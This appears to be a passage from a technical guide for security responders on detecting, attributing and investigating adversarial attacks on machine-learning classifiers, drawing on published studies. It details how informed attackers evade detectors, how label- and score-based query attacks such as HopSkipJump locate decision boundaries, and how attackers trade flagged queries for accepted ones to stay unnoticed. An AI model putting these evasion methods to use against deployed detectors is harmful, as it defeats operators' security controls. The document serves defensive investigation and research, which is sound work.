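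Cao and Gong used the vote to get correct labels, but a responder can also treat a disagreement between the vote and the model's answer as a warning. With 10,000 sampled points, the standard error of each label's share is at most 0.5 percentage points, so sampling error is rarely a problem. The vote also suggests what the original class may have been.

In *The Odds are Odd*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) found that adding noise to an altered image usually failed to restore the correct label on their networks, but did move the scores towards the correct class. For each alternative class, their test measures how much noise raises that class's score, on average, relative to the predicted class's score, and compares this with the usual rise for training images. Suppose a model labels an image as a truck, and noise raises the cat score relative to the truck score by an average of 3. If the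 usual rise for real trucks is 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standardised value is (3 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 5, and the test would probably flag the image as an altered cat.

The two teams disagree about why noise works. Cao and Gong attribute it to adversarial examples lying close to the decision boundary. Roth and colleagues found that adversarial images were slightly farther from the nearest boundary than natural ones, with average ℓ2 distances of 0.37 and 0.27. The choice of attack probably explains much of the disagreement. Cao and Gong's main attacks sought the smallest successful change, while Roth's team allowed changes up to a fixed size, which often moved the image well past the boundary. A responder therefore shouldn't judge whether an input is an attack by its distance from the boundary.

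*A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, 2026) offers a geometric reason to use both noise and filtering. Noise works if the misclassified inputs form thin strands, because a random step usually leaves the strand, but it fails if they form a large ball. A filter pushes an input back towards natural images, so it fails if the misclassified region comes very close to the original. The combination was used to make classifiers more accurate under attack, not to detect attacks. Against a standard ℓ∞ attack on CIFAR-10, an ordinary network was 0.2% accurate. Filtering raised this to 1.0%, noise to 25.5%, and the two together to 36.5%. Against an attack designed for randomised models, the combination was only 18.9% accurate.

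### Attackers who know about the test

Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten detection methods from seven papers in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, which NIST's taxonomy cites. They tested each method against attackers who didn't know about it and attackers who knew everything about it. Where it was informative, they also tested attackers who knew the type of detector but not its parameters.

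Six of the ten detectors performed much worse than their designers had believed, even against attackers who didn't know a detector was in use, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack. One detector had caught 99% of examples from simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, the best version they could train caught 81%, with a false positive rate of 28%. Another seemed to work on MNIST because the border pixels of normal digits are almost always black, while attacks tended to lighten them slightly. On CIFAR-10, whose images have no such borders, the difference vanished. A third assumed that adversarial images would have unlikely features, but on CIFAR-10 the adversarial version looked more likely than its original 80% of the time.

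Carlini and Wagner tested ten methods of detecting adversarial inputs and, with complete knowledge of each, evaded them all. The most resistant method randomly switched off parts of the network and measured how much the answers varied. Evading it on CIFAR-10 required changes about five times as large, but people still couldn't see them. Keeping a detector's parameters secret gave little protection. When Carlini and Wagner trained their own copy of one detector on separate data, 98% of the examples they prepared on the copy also fooled the original.

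Researchers then began to test their own defences against informed attackers, but they often didn't test them well enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented thirteen defences of various kinds that their designers had already tried to circumvent. Xu and colleagues also tested feature squeezing on MNIST against an informed attacker, who succeeded 68% of the time with unlimited changes but only 1% when no pixel could change by more than 0.3. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) then reported that stronger settings of existing attacks could bypass feature squeezing with little visible distortion.

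Roth and colleagues reported results for both kinds of attacker on CIFAR-10, which makes it possible to calculate how much a flag is worth in each case:

| Network | Unaware attacker: detected / false positives | Likelihood ratio | Informed attacker: detected / false positives | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide residual network | 99.1% / 0.2% | about 500 | 71.4% / 4.5% | 16 |
| Seven-layer network | 95.0% / 0.8% | about 120 | 75.5% / 2.8% | 27 |
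| Four-layer network | 93.8% / 1.4% | 67 | 81.3% / 4.1% | 20 |

Even the last column may be too favourable. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) describes later work that exposed flaws in the test with an attack tailored to it. That work attributed the failure to the common misconception that a test built for certain adversarial examples will work for all of them.

Most of these tests detect side effects of particular attack methods, so they can miss an input that is misclassified without showing those side effects. The detectors described here date from 2017 to 2019, so their published rates are a poor guide to performance against current attacks. For a newer detector, a responder should first look for results against informed attackers, then check whether those results are plausible.

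### Tramèr's argument

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that anyone with a detector robust to changes of size ε could use it to build a classifier robust to changes of size ε/2.

A detector here is a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust on an image x up to distance ε if it accepts x and labels it correctly, and if it either rejects or correctly labels every input within ε of x.

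Now suppose an attacker changes x by at most ε/2 to produce x̂. The new classifier first runs the detector on x̂ and, if the detector accepts it, uses the detector's label. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and uses the label of that input, x′. The result is always correct, for the following reasons:

1. The search always finds something, because the original x is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it.
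2. Whatever x′ the search finds is within ε of x, because it is at most ε/2 from x̂, which is at most ε/2 from x.
3. By assumption, the detector gives the right label to every input within ε of x that it accepts. The label of x′ is therefore right.
4. If the detector accepts x̂ at once, its label is right for the same reason.

The classifier built from the detector is robust on every image where the detector is robust, so if the detector is robust on 75% of images, the classifier is robust on at least 75%. The classifier needs no extra training data, but it is inefficient because no one knows a fast way to search every input near the input x̂ when the detector is a deep network.

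Tramèr applied the result to 14 published detectors. One paper claimed that its detector was robust on 75% of CIFAR-10 images for ℓ2 changes of up to 2.9. That implied a slow classifier with 75% accuracy for changes of up to 1.45, while the best classifier known had 30% accuracy for changes of that size. The claims for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier far better than any in existence, but none of the papers mentioned such an advance.

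The proof doesn't rule out these claims, because slow classifiers may be much more robust than fast ones. Tramèr doubts this because the evidence suggests that robust classifiers are limited by training data rather than computing time, but he acknowledges that no one knows. His stronger reason for doubting the claims is that most of the detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks. Because classifiers keep improving, a new detector's claim should also be compared with the best classifiers of its own time. Stalder and colleagues, for example, raised one CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under a standard set of attacks from 58% to 67%, or to 62% when the attacks accounted for randomness.

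The theorem also doesn't rule out useful detection. It concerns detectors that withstand every possible change within ε, whereas a responder may face an attacker who used a standard method and never considered detection. Step 2 relies on the distance measure obeying the triangle inequality, and the usual measure of a patch's size doesn't obey it. The theorem also covers only detectors that examine the input alone, so it doesn't limit what a responder can learn from account records or a recovered original.

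### The advantage of testing after the event

A responder has one advantage over a live detector, because a stored input can no longer change. The responder can run many tests, including slow ones, and can choose tests that the attacker didn't know about.

Examining a single suspicious input leaves time for tests that would be too slow to run on every input. If one run of the model takes a millisecond, running it on 10,000 noisy copies of the input takes 10 seconds. For a service that receives a million inputs a day, the same test would take about 116 days of computing for each day's inputs.

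More time to examine an input helps only if the test measures something that distinguishes attacks from natural inputs. Tramèr also proved the reverse of his theorem, that a classifier robust to perturbations of size ε/2 yields a slow detector robust to perturbations of size ε. The detector rejects an input if any other input within ε/2 gets a different label. A responder could have time for an approximate search for such inputs, but an ordinary classifier isn't robust enough for the detector to work. In Roth's tests, changes of at most 8/255 per pixel reduced a network's accuracy from 96.2% to 2.6%. At that search distance, the detector would reject more than nine in ten natural images, however long it ran.

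Secrecy helps most if the attacker made the input without considering this kind of test, and less if the attacker prepared for the whole family of tests. When Xu and colleagues randomised one setting of their MNIST test, the informed attacker's success rate fell from 68% to 17%. It rose again to 46.5% when the attacker prepared for several possible settings, although many of the altered digits became unrecognisable. Fresh random noise has the same limitation, since an attacker can make an input that survives most noise without knowing the exact values. Secrecy also becomes less useful during a long campaign, because if the operator blocks accounts soon after a test flags their inputs, the attacker can learn what the test catches and change the next input.

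Running more tests raises the chance of a false alarm, as it does with the tests for distribution shift. Ten independent tests, each with a false positive rate of 5%, would flag about 40% of normal inputs at least once. The responder should therefore choose the tests and thresholds before looking at the results, and run the whole set on stored normal inputs to measure how often it raises a false alarm.

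Those ordinary inputs should include known innocent errors, which may fail the tests more often than other normal images. Published false positive rates describe normal images in general, most of which the model labels correctly, but the responder already knows or suspects that the model got this input wrong. Roth's wide residual network misclassified 3.8% of normal images, and the test flagged 0.2% of all normal images. In the worst case, all of those false alarms were on misclassified images. The test would then have flagged about 5% of innocent errors, and the likelihood ratio for a flag would be about 19 instead of 500.

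A negative result is also weaker evidence if the attacker planned for the test. With the same network, passing the test divides the odds of an attack by about 110 if the attacker was unaware of it, but only by about 3 if the attacker planned for it. Since the responder seldom knows which case applies, a clean result from a well-known test isn't enough to close an investigation.

### Recovering the original

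A responder who finds the unaltered original can measure the change directly instead of inferring it. The original may be a public photograph, an earlier upload or a known malicious file.

An adversarial image with only small changes is easy to match to its original. Roth and colleagues compared each adversarial image's distance from its original with its distance from the nearest other image in the data set. For an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the ratio averaged 0.075, so the original was about 13 times closer than the nearest other image. A nearest-neighbour search would easily find the original if the collection contained it. Cropping or rotating the image would make the search harder because it changes most pixel values, even though the picture looks much the same.

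Once the responder has both the suspicious input and its original, they first confirm that the two have the same true class and that the model labels only the original correctly. Subtracting one from the other then gives the exact change and its size. A close match proves only that the two files are related, because resizing or compression could have caused the difference. The responder can test for this by applying common resizing and compression settings to the original and checking whether any of them produces the same error.

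The responder can also compare the suspicious input with random changes of the same size to the original. If none of 10,000 such changes alters the label, the responder can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.03% of them would, so random noise is a very unlikely explanation for the error. If ordinary processing does not reproduce the error either, a designed change becomes much more probable, even if the input passed every other test.

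An attacker can prevent comparison with the original by starting from a private photograph or a newly written file, so failing to find an original is not evidence that the input is unaltered.

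## Identifying the algorithm that made an adversarial input

Subtracting the original from a suspicious input may also show which algorithm the attacker used, because the many published algorithms for making adversarial examples tend to leave different patterns. If two incidents involve the same unusual algorithm, they may have a common source. The algorithm is also evidence of the attacker's access, since some algorithms need a model's gradients and others need only its outputs. A responder who can reproduce the attack can run it on other inputs to see how many the system gets wrong, then run it again after a fix.

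Most experiments use a few well-known algorithms. The fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by the same amount, up or down, in a single step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and trims any change that exceeds the budget. The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier. These methods all use gradients, whereas Square Attack tries random changes and needs only the model's outputs. On the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255, the fast gradient sign method with a budget of 4 changes almost every pixel value by +4 or −4, while PGD also produces changes in between.

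Much of this research belongs to Reverse Engineering of Deceptions, a programme that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) set up around 2020. *Adversarial Attack Attribution* (Dotter, Xie and colleagues, 2021) quotes the programme's aim of developing techniques that "automatically reverse engineer the tool-chains behind attacks". For an adversarial example, the tool-chain is the algorithm, its settings and the model the attacker ran it on. *Representation Learning to Classify and Detect Adversarial Attacks* (Villalba, Joshi and colleagues, 2021), which DARPA funded, adds that this information could help to identify the attackers.

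### With and without the original

Nicholson and Emanuele (2023), in *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, measured how much having the original image helps to identify the attack. They attacked a network that classifies photographs, using the fast gradient sign method, Square Attack and two versions of PGD, each at four perturbation sizes, plus an adversarial patch. They then trained a second network to tell these 17 classes of attack apart, a task where a random guess would be right about 6% of the time. On new images, the second network was right 99.4% of the time when given the exact difference between the attacked image and the original, and 54.8% of the time when given only the attacked image.

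A responder who can't find the original can try to reconstruct it. If x is the original, δ the attacker's change and x′ = x + δ the attacked image, the responder computes a reconstruction x̂ and subtracts it:

δ̂ = x′ − x̂ = δ + (x − x̂)

The estimate δ̂ therefore combines the attacker's change with any reconstruction error. Suppose an attack raises a pixel from 120 to 124. If the reconstruction gives 121, the estimate is 124 − 121 = 3, close to the true change of 4. If the pixel lies in fine texture and the reconstruction smooths it to 112, the estimate is 12, and 8 of that is lost texture.

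Nicholson and Emanuele made their reconstructions with ordinary JPEG compression, which tends to discard small designed changes. Using the resulting estimates of the changes, which they call fingerprints, the network identified the algorithm correctly 85.05% of the time, compared with 55.4% for compressed sensing, a more elaborate method. The smallest changes caused the most errors. When the researchers added four more small sizes of change for one version of PGD, accuracy fell to 72.1% with JPEG but was still 97.2% with the exact changes.

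Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues (2021), in *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples*, trained a network to estimate the change an attack had made to an image. Their classifier had to choose between five attacks and "unaltered". On CIFAR-10, it was right 57.5% of the time from the image alone and 94.2% when also given the estimated change, the same as with the exact change. On Tiny ImageNet, whose images are larger and more varied, the estimate raised accuracy from 59.4% to 85.5%, compared with 95.7% for the exact change. The network that estimated the change had learned from original images paired with versions altered by the same five attacks, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

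The JPEG method may fail if a service compressed an upload before storing it. Compressing the stored file again at the same quality changes it very little, so the fingerprint is almost blank. Nicholson and Emanuele took their fingerprints directly from the attacked images they generated, so a responder shouldn't expect 85% accuracy on recompressed files.

### Traces in pixel statistics

Another approach is to process the image so that the picture's content fades and the attacker's change stands out. Goebel, Bunk and colleagues (2021), in *Attribution of Gradient Based Adversarial Attacks for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions*, tested two methods from image forensics:

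- A Laplacian filter replaces each pixel with the sum of its eight neighbours minus eight times its own value. Where every pixel is 100, the result is 800 − 800 = 0. If an attack raises one pixel to 102, the result there is 800 − 816 = −16.
- A co-occurrence table counts how often each pixel value appears next to each other value. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so most of the counts lie near the table's diagonal. Adversarial noise spreads them out.

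The team attacked two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16, with the fast gradient sign method and PGD at several settings. Co-occurrence tables worked best for telling the two algorithms and unaltered images apart, with an average accuracy of 97.8%, compared with 96.1% for the Laplacian filter and 91.9% for unprocessed images. But they were worse than unprocessed images for identifying which classifier the attacker had used (86.5% compared with 92.5%), possibly because the tables don't record where in the image each pair of pixels lies.

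Goebel's network classified unprocessed images much more accurately than Nicholson and Emanuele's did, reaching 92.8% across all 13 of its classes. The two studies used different attacks, but they also trained their networks differently. Goebel's network had already learned to classify photographs, while Nicholson and Emanuele's started from random weights, and its accuracy on attacked images varied widely between training runs. The figure of 54.8% may therefore understate how much can be learned from an attacked image without processing.

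An attack's settings, such as the number of steps and the step size, are harder to recover than its algorithm. Goebel and colleagues estimated each setting by averaging its values in the training data, weighted by the network's outputs. If the network gives 0.6 to "8 steps" and 0.2 to "16 steps", the estimate is (0.6 × 8 + 0.2 × 16) / 0.8 = 10 steps. An estimate made this way cannot fall outside the range in the training data. In tests on PGD attacks with 8, 12 or 16 steps, the best root-mean-square error was 3.4 steps. Always answering 12 would give an error of about 3.3 if the three values were equally common, so the step-count estimates were no better than a constant guess, though the step-size estimates were.

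Treating every combination of algorithm, model and setting as a separate class soon becomes unmanageable. Guo, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Attribution of Adversarial Attacks via Multi-Task Learning*, point out that three algorithms, five models and 20 settings make 300 classes, while five algorithms and eight models would make 800. Their 300-class network identified the right combination for 61.2% of ImageNet images, but for only 26% of those from the Carlini–Wagner attack. A network that predicted the algorithm, model and setting separately got the algorithm right 99.78% of the time and the model 97.84%. However, these attacks were unusually strong. For the fast gradient sign method and PGD, the maximum change allowed per pixel ranged from 10/255 to 200/255, and a change near the upper end would be obvious to anyone looking at the picture.

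### The model behind the attack

An attacker's change depends partly on the model used to compute it, which may be the target or a surrogate. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?*, investigated how much a change reveals about that model. They trained image classifiers with 135 different designs, combining five architectures with three options for each of three other properties:

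- the kernel size, which is the width of the patch that each of the network's filters examines;
- the activation function, which the network applies to the output of each unit;
- the sparsity, which is the share of weights set to zero.

In one set of tests, on CIFAR-10, the architecture was always the same and a second network had to infer the other three properties. A guess would be right 33% of the time. Average accuracy depended heavily on the attack:

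| Attack | From the attacked image | From the estimated change | From the exact change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 78.8% | 94.2% | 96.9% |
| PGD (ℓ∞) | 66.6% | 83.2% | 95.1% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 35.4% | 64.5% | 96.7% |
| NES, which estimates gradients from queries | 40.8% | 58.9% | 83.3% |
| Square Attack (ℓ∞) | 38.9% | 44.1% | 44.4% |

Because Square Attack doesn't use gradients, its changes carry little information about the model, and having the original input hardly helps. Each percentage also covers only one property. If the prediction for each of the three properties is right 83.2% of the time and the errors are independent, all three predictions are right only 58% of the time.

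If the inferred properties match the responder's own model, the attacker may have had a copy of it; otherwise, the attacker probably used a surrogate. But Yao and colleagues found that when attacks transfer easily between two models, it is also hard to tell from an attack which of the two it was made on. An attack made on a surrogate must transfer to the target to fool it, so responders will tend to see attacks for which the surrogate and the target are hard to tell apart.

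Identifying the surrogate can still help a defender repair the classifier. A target that shared all three properties with the surrogate classified none of the attacked images correctly, while one that differed in all three classified 66.3% correctly, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary images. An attacker who noticed the change could switch to another surrogate.

A responder who has the original input and suspects a particular model can also rerun the attack and compare the results. The fast gradient sign method involves no randomness, so using it on the same original, model and settings reproduces the same change. A pixel-by-pixel match would be much stronger evidence than a classifier's label. PGD often starts from a random point, so a second run may not match even if the responder has the right model.

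### Algorithms outside the training data

Most of these classifiers can only output classes they were trained on, so they attribute an input made by a new algorithm to one of the algorithms in their training data. *Face-trace* (2026) describes the same problem in programs that identify which generator made a synthetic face.

Villalba and colleagues trained a classifier to identify attacks on systems that recognise speakers by voice. It was right 90.2% of the time when its training data included every attack in the test. They then left the Carlini–Wagner attacks out of the training data and tested how well they could tell whether two recordings contained the same attack, which a responder needs to know to link two incidents. The equal error rate, measured at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally frequent, was 12.6% for familiar attacks and 41.5% for unfamiliar ones,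 where random guessing gives 50%. At those thresholds, a reported match is about 7 times as likely when two recordings contain the same attack as when they contain different ones (87.4 / 12.6) if the attacks are familiar, but only about 1.4 times as likely (58.5 / 41.5) if they are unfamiliar.

Recognising that an attack was new was somewhat easier, with an equal error rate of 19%. That figure assumes the responder already knows that every recording contains an attack, and it rose to 37.3% when the test included unaltered recordings. When the team applied the classifier to attacks on a different kind of system, one that transcribes speech, it was right 5% of the time and labelled about half of the attacked recordings as unaltered.

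No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether attack algorithms can be identified when they are unfamiliar or when they are used in real incidents. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026) reports 97% accuracy in telling apart eight attacks on network intrusion detectors. All eight were produced by one public toolkit using a single surrogate model, and they altered numerical summaries of network traffic instead of the traffic itself. Alatawi cautions that the result does not cover unseen methods.

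The closest recent evidence is about image generators. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) tested a classifier on images from 17 known and 10 unknown generators. The classifier's confidence indicated fairly well which images came from an unknown generator, except when that generator was a modified version of a known one. In those cases, the classifier confidently attributed the images to the known version. Modifying a public attack tool might cause the same mistake.

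### From an algorithm to an attacker

Even a correct identification may be little help in working out who was responsible, because anyone can download the common algorithms. Dotter and colleagues, for example, made their own attacks with CleverHans, a public toolkit.

An algorithm label is stronger evidence that a particular group made an attack when few other attackers use that algorithm. Suppose a group is known to use algorithm A, and a classifier recognises A 85% of the time and mislabels 1% of other attacks as A. If half of all other attackers also use A, the classifier labels 0.5 × 85% + 0.5 × 1% = 43% of their attacks as A, so the label's likelihood ratio in favour of the group is 85 / 43, or about 2. If only one in 1,000 other attackers uses A, the classifier labels about 1.1% of their attacks as A, and the ratio is about 78.

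A match to a private algorithm would therefore be much better evidence about the attacker than a match to a public one. But a classifier needs examples of adversarial inputs made by an algorithm to learn to recognise it, and a responder is unlikely to have many from a private one. The high published accuracies are for public algorithms, where a match is least informative about the attacker.

An attacker can also mislead the responder on purpose, for example by using an algorithm associated with someone else. Dotter and colleagues expect their method of identifying the model to fail if an attacker combines several models, and they warn that an attacker with access to the identifying network could design inputs to fool it. They also cite earlier work disputing that the sophistication of a cyberattack shows who carried it out. A gradient-based attack, for example, shows only that the attacker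 had the gradients of some model, possibly one that anyone can download.

Many evasions are made without an attack algorithm. Phishers who crop or blur a logo by hand leave no algorithmic pattern to recognise, but a classifier trained to identify attack algorithms will still assign the image to one of them if it has no "unknown" class. Account and network data are usually better evidence of who was behind an attack. Even if the attacker is unknown, knowing that a change was probably made with PGD helps the responder test a repair by running PGD against the repaired system.

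## How attackers search for a decision boundary with queries

An attacker without a model's gradients can still find an adversarial example by querying the model and studying its outputs. A responder may learn more about the attack from these queries than from the final input.

A probing campaign differs from ordinary use in its purpose, which is to learn how the model responds, and in how the sender chooses queries. In an adaptive search, the sender chooses each query based on earlier answers, usually to locate the decision boundary. In a survey, the sender tries to cover as much of the model's behaviour as possible, usually to train a surrogate, and could write all the queries before seeing any answers.

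Several innocent activities look similar in a log:

- A retry repeats a query that failed, for example because the connection timed out. The input is identical each time, and the repeats stop once an answer arrives.
- A load test measures how many queries the service can handle. The answers have no effect on what the sender submits next.
- A benchmark measures accuracy on a set of labelled inputs. The sender usually submits each input once, which is also how an attacker might collect training data for a surrogate.
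- An authorised security test may use an attacker's algorithms and leave the same traces. The responder has to check whether someone gave permission for that account and those dates.

Some honest users also change their queries in response to earlier answers. A seller may reword an advertisement several times until a filter accepts it. Dependence on earlier answers is therefore evidence of a search, but not of an attack.

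### Searching with labels alone

Most attacks that see only the hard label follow the same loop, as Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) explain in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*. A well-known example is HopSkipJump, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) introduced in *HopSkipJumpAttack*. Suppose a service blocks an image and the attacker wants a version that it accepts. The attack has five steps:

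1. Find any input on the far side of the boundary, for example by adding noise to the image until the label changes.
2. Use binary search to find where the boundary lies between that input and the original.
3. Query many points close to the boundary to estimate which direction leads away from the original class.
4. Step in that direction. If the new point falls back into the original class, halve the step and try again.
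5. Return to step 2 from the new point, which usually leads to a place on the boundary closer to the original.

Binary search queries the midpoint between an input with the original label and one with a different label, then keeps the half in which the label changes. If the two inputs start 10 apart, the gap after k queries is 10/2ᵏ, so locating the boundary to within 0.01 takes ten queries. In general, the number of queries is log₂(initial gap / tolerance), rounded up. HopSkipJump's published ℓ2 settings require a much finer tolerance, which takes 18 queries for a CIFAR-10 image and 26 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels.

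These queries all lie on a straight line between the same two images, and the distance from one query to the next halves each time. A responder who has the raw inputs can check for both patterns.

For step 3, HopSkipJump draws B random directions u₁ to u_B, each of length 1, and queries the point a small distance δ from the boundary point x in each direction. It records φ = +1 if the point has the label the attacker wants and φ = −1 if it doesn't. The estimated direction is

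v = (1/B) Σ φ(x + δu_b) u_b

The formula adds the directions that worked and subtracts those that didn't. Suppose the boundary is a vertical line in two dimensions and the attacker wants to move right. The directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) work, while (−0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6) fail. Adding the first pair and subtracting the second gives (2.8, 0), and dividing by 4 gives (0.7, 0), which points straight to the right. With thousands of dimensions, the estimate is much noisier and needs more samples.

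Binary search never lands exactly on the boundary, so one answer may be more common than the other. Chen and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the average φ from each φ. If 70 of 100 points succeed, the average is (70 − 30)/100 = 0.4, so each success counts as 0.6 and each failure as −1.4.

The sampling step leaves the most visible trace. In tests on ImageNet, Debenedetti and colleagues found that sampling accounted for 93% of HopSkipJump's queries. These queries arrive in bursts of 100 in the first round, 141 in the second and 200 in the fourth, because the burst size grows with the square root of the round number. The points in each burst are very close together. For a CIFAR-10 image at an ℓ2 distance of 5 from the original, δ is about 5/3,072 = 0.0016, spread over the image's 3,072 pixel values. If the service stores its inputs as ordinary 8-bit images, the whole burst will look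 like copies of one picture.

The older, simpler Boundary Attack starts with an input on the far side of the boundary, makes a small random change that brings it closer to the original, and keeps the change only if the input stays on the far side. Chen and colleagues point out that it makes no use of the information in the changes it rejects. On CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump needed 1,000 queries per image to bring roughly 70% of images within 8/255 per pixel of their originals, while Boundary Attack needed 20,000. A responder may therefore see hundreds to tens of thousands of queries for one adversarial example.

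### Searching with scores

An attacker who can see the classifier's scores can tell whether a change helped even when the label stays the same, so they can start from the original image without first finding the boundary. Square Attack changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that improve the attacker's score. In 100 trials on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255, Eykholt and colleagues found that the attack needed an average of 63 queries against an ordinary network and 72 against one trained to resist attacks.

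In the log of such a search, unlike that of HopSkipJump, the label may stay the same until the last query while the score for the original class gradually falls. A responder who looks only for changing labels could miss the search.

In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) use this trend to distinguish attacks from security camera stills. Successive stills share most of their background, so they can look like an attacker's queries. But a still doesn't depend on the model's answer to the previous one, so the researchers expect the scores to show no trend over time. That may not hold for every camera, since a slowly darkening scene could also change the scores steadily.

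### The signatures and when they disappear

The traces depend on what the attacker can see. With indirect feedback, the attacker learns the result late, or sees only what the wider system did:

| Signature | Label-only search | Score-based search | Indirect feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicate inputs | Yes | Yes | Remains, but over days or weeks |
| Answers alternating between two classes | Yes | Rare before the end | Disappears |
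| Small gap between the top two scores | For most queries | Near the end | Mostly disappears |
| Shrinking steps | Yes | Depends on the algorithm | Disappears |
| Bursts of similar size | In HopSkipJump and similar attacks | Depends on the algorithm | Disappears |

None of these signatures is conclusive by itself. The phishing detector that Apruzzese's team studied gave thousands of uncertain answers in a month, so a single small gap between scores is weak evidence of an attack. A hundred such gaps on nearly identical images are much harder to explain as ordinary use. The responder can see these gaps in the service's records even if the attacker received only labels.

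Real systems often give only indirect feedback. Apruzzese and colleagues explain that a spammer usually can't tell which layer of Facebook's defences blocked them. To get feedback from the commercial phishing detector, an attacker would have to subscribe to the company's product, visit the phishing page and wait for the page to appear on a blocklist.

A binary search is impractical under these conditions because each step requires a quick, reliable answer. Four of the five signatures appear when an attacker acts on such answers, so they should largely disappear. Near-duplicates should remain, since the attacker still has to try different versions of the same malicious content. If the responses are inconsistent, as Facebook's can be, the attacker may also resend identical inputs, which makes the campaign look more like a series of retries.

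### Why flagged queries cost more

Many security classifiers exist to block bad content. Debenedetti and colleagues call a query flagged if the classifier labels it as bad, whatever its true class. A flagged query can lead the service to slow down or close an account, while an accepted one attracts little attention. They write the attacker's cost as

cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged

where Q_total is the number of queries, Q_flagged is the number flagged, c₀ is the cost of any query, and c_flagged is the additional cost of a flag.

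To measure both numbers, the researchers attacked an ImageNet classifier and counted a query as flagged if it kept the image's original label. HopSkipJump needed a median of 1,752 queries to bring the images within an ℓ2 distance of 10, of which 953 (54%) were flagged. Boundary Attack needed 4,555, of which 3,843 (84%) were flagged. In every attack they measured, at least half of the queries were flagged, so an attacker on a real service would probably lose many accounts.

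Suppose each query costs $0.001 and the service closes a $1 account after ten flags, so each flag costs another $0.10. HopSkipJump's 1,752 queries would cost $1.75 and its 953 flags $95.30, for a total of about $97.

This gives attackers a reason to replace flagged queries with accepted ones. The researchers' modified version of HopSkipJump reduced flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 but made 350 to 1,400 times as many accepted queries. At the low end of both ranges, the attack in the example would cost about $344 instead of $97. The researchers estimate that the modification is worthwhile only if a flagged query costs about 1,000 times as much as an accepted one. The trade-off was much better for RayS, an attack that limits the ℓ∞ size of the change. Its modified version reduced flagged queries by a factor of 2.1 to 2.5 and made only 2.1 to 3.4 times as many accepted ones.

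A responder who keeps only flagged queries could therefore miss most of a campaign. *Rewriting the Budget*, a 2025 paper on attacks that trade off flagged queries against accepted ones, notes that the earlier modified attacks could make millions of accepted queries for every hundred flagged. That volume of traffic is itself conspicuous unless the attacker spreads it over many accounts.

### How people probe

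People who understand the target may need far fewer queries than these algorithms, and their queries look different. Apruzzese and colleagues analysed a contest in the 2021 Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition (MLSEC), in which teams had 42 days to alter ten phishing pages so that seven detectors would accept them. Each altered page had to look the same as the original in a browser. Each detector returned the probability that a page was phishing, and the page evaded that detector if the probability was below 0.1.

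Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The first- and third-placed teams, which used 320 and 608 queries, relied only on their knowledge of phishing and web pages. The fourth team probably automated its queries.

In Kaspersky's *How we took part in MLSEC and (almost) won*, the team says it had planned to train surrogates but gave up the idea when it saw that the leading team had needed only 343 queries. Submitting all ten pages to all seven detectors took 70 queries, so 343 queries amounted to fewer than five full submissions.

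They began with harmless pages, such as one from Wikipedia, and found that four of the detectors scored even these well above 0.1. When they suspected that the detectors were reacting to a particular script, they submitted a page containing only that script. They noticed that three detectors often gave the same score, so they tested pages on only one of the three to save queries.

Each of these queries tested an idea about the detectors, and the changes between them were often large. A tool that looked for small steps or regular bursts would probably have found nothing. The altered phishing pages had to look like their originals, so comparing screenshots would have connected them even where their code had little in common, but the harmless test pages would still have looked unrelated.

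A real attacker would send more queries than the contest teams did, because the rules rewarded teams for using fewer. The contest also gave teams exact scores, which a real phisher seldom gets. Query counts are also a poor measure of effort. The winning entry took two people 42 days, while one person completed the third-placed entry in 12. A responder should therefore expect some skilled attackers to probe slowly and leave only a few hundred queries, mixed with ordinary traffic.

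### Copying the model and searching offline

Campaigns are hardest to recognise when the attacker uses queries only to train a surrogate model, then searches for the boundary on the surrogate. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, records two cases in which researchers did this.

In 2019, researchers found that Proofpoint's email protection system left its model's scores in email headers. They sent many emails through the system, collected the scores and trained a copy of the model. They used the copy offline to find words that raised or lowered the score, then wrote malicious emails that got past the real system.

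In the other case, from 2021, Kaspersky's researchers tested their own company's malware detector. They scanned a collection of malicious and clean files, labelled each file with the detector's output and trained surrogate models on the labelled files. They then used the surrogates' gradients to alter malware and tested the altered files on the detector. MITRE records that most of the altered files evaded detection.

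According to Kaspersky, the target was a simple network similar to the one in its product, which combines its models with other detection methods. The experiment is therefore good evidence that attacks prepared on a surrogate can transfer to a malware model, but not that they would evade the whole product. With full access to the network, the researchers had made it miss about 89% of the malicious files. Attacks prepared on the surrogates gave similar results but needed more steps, all of them offline.

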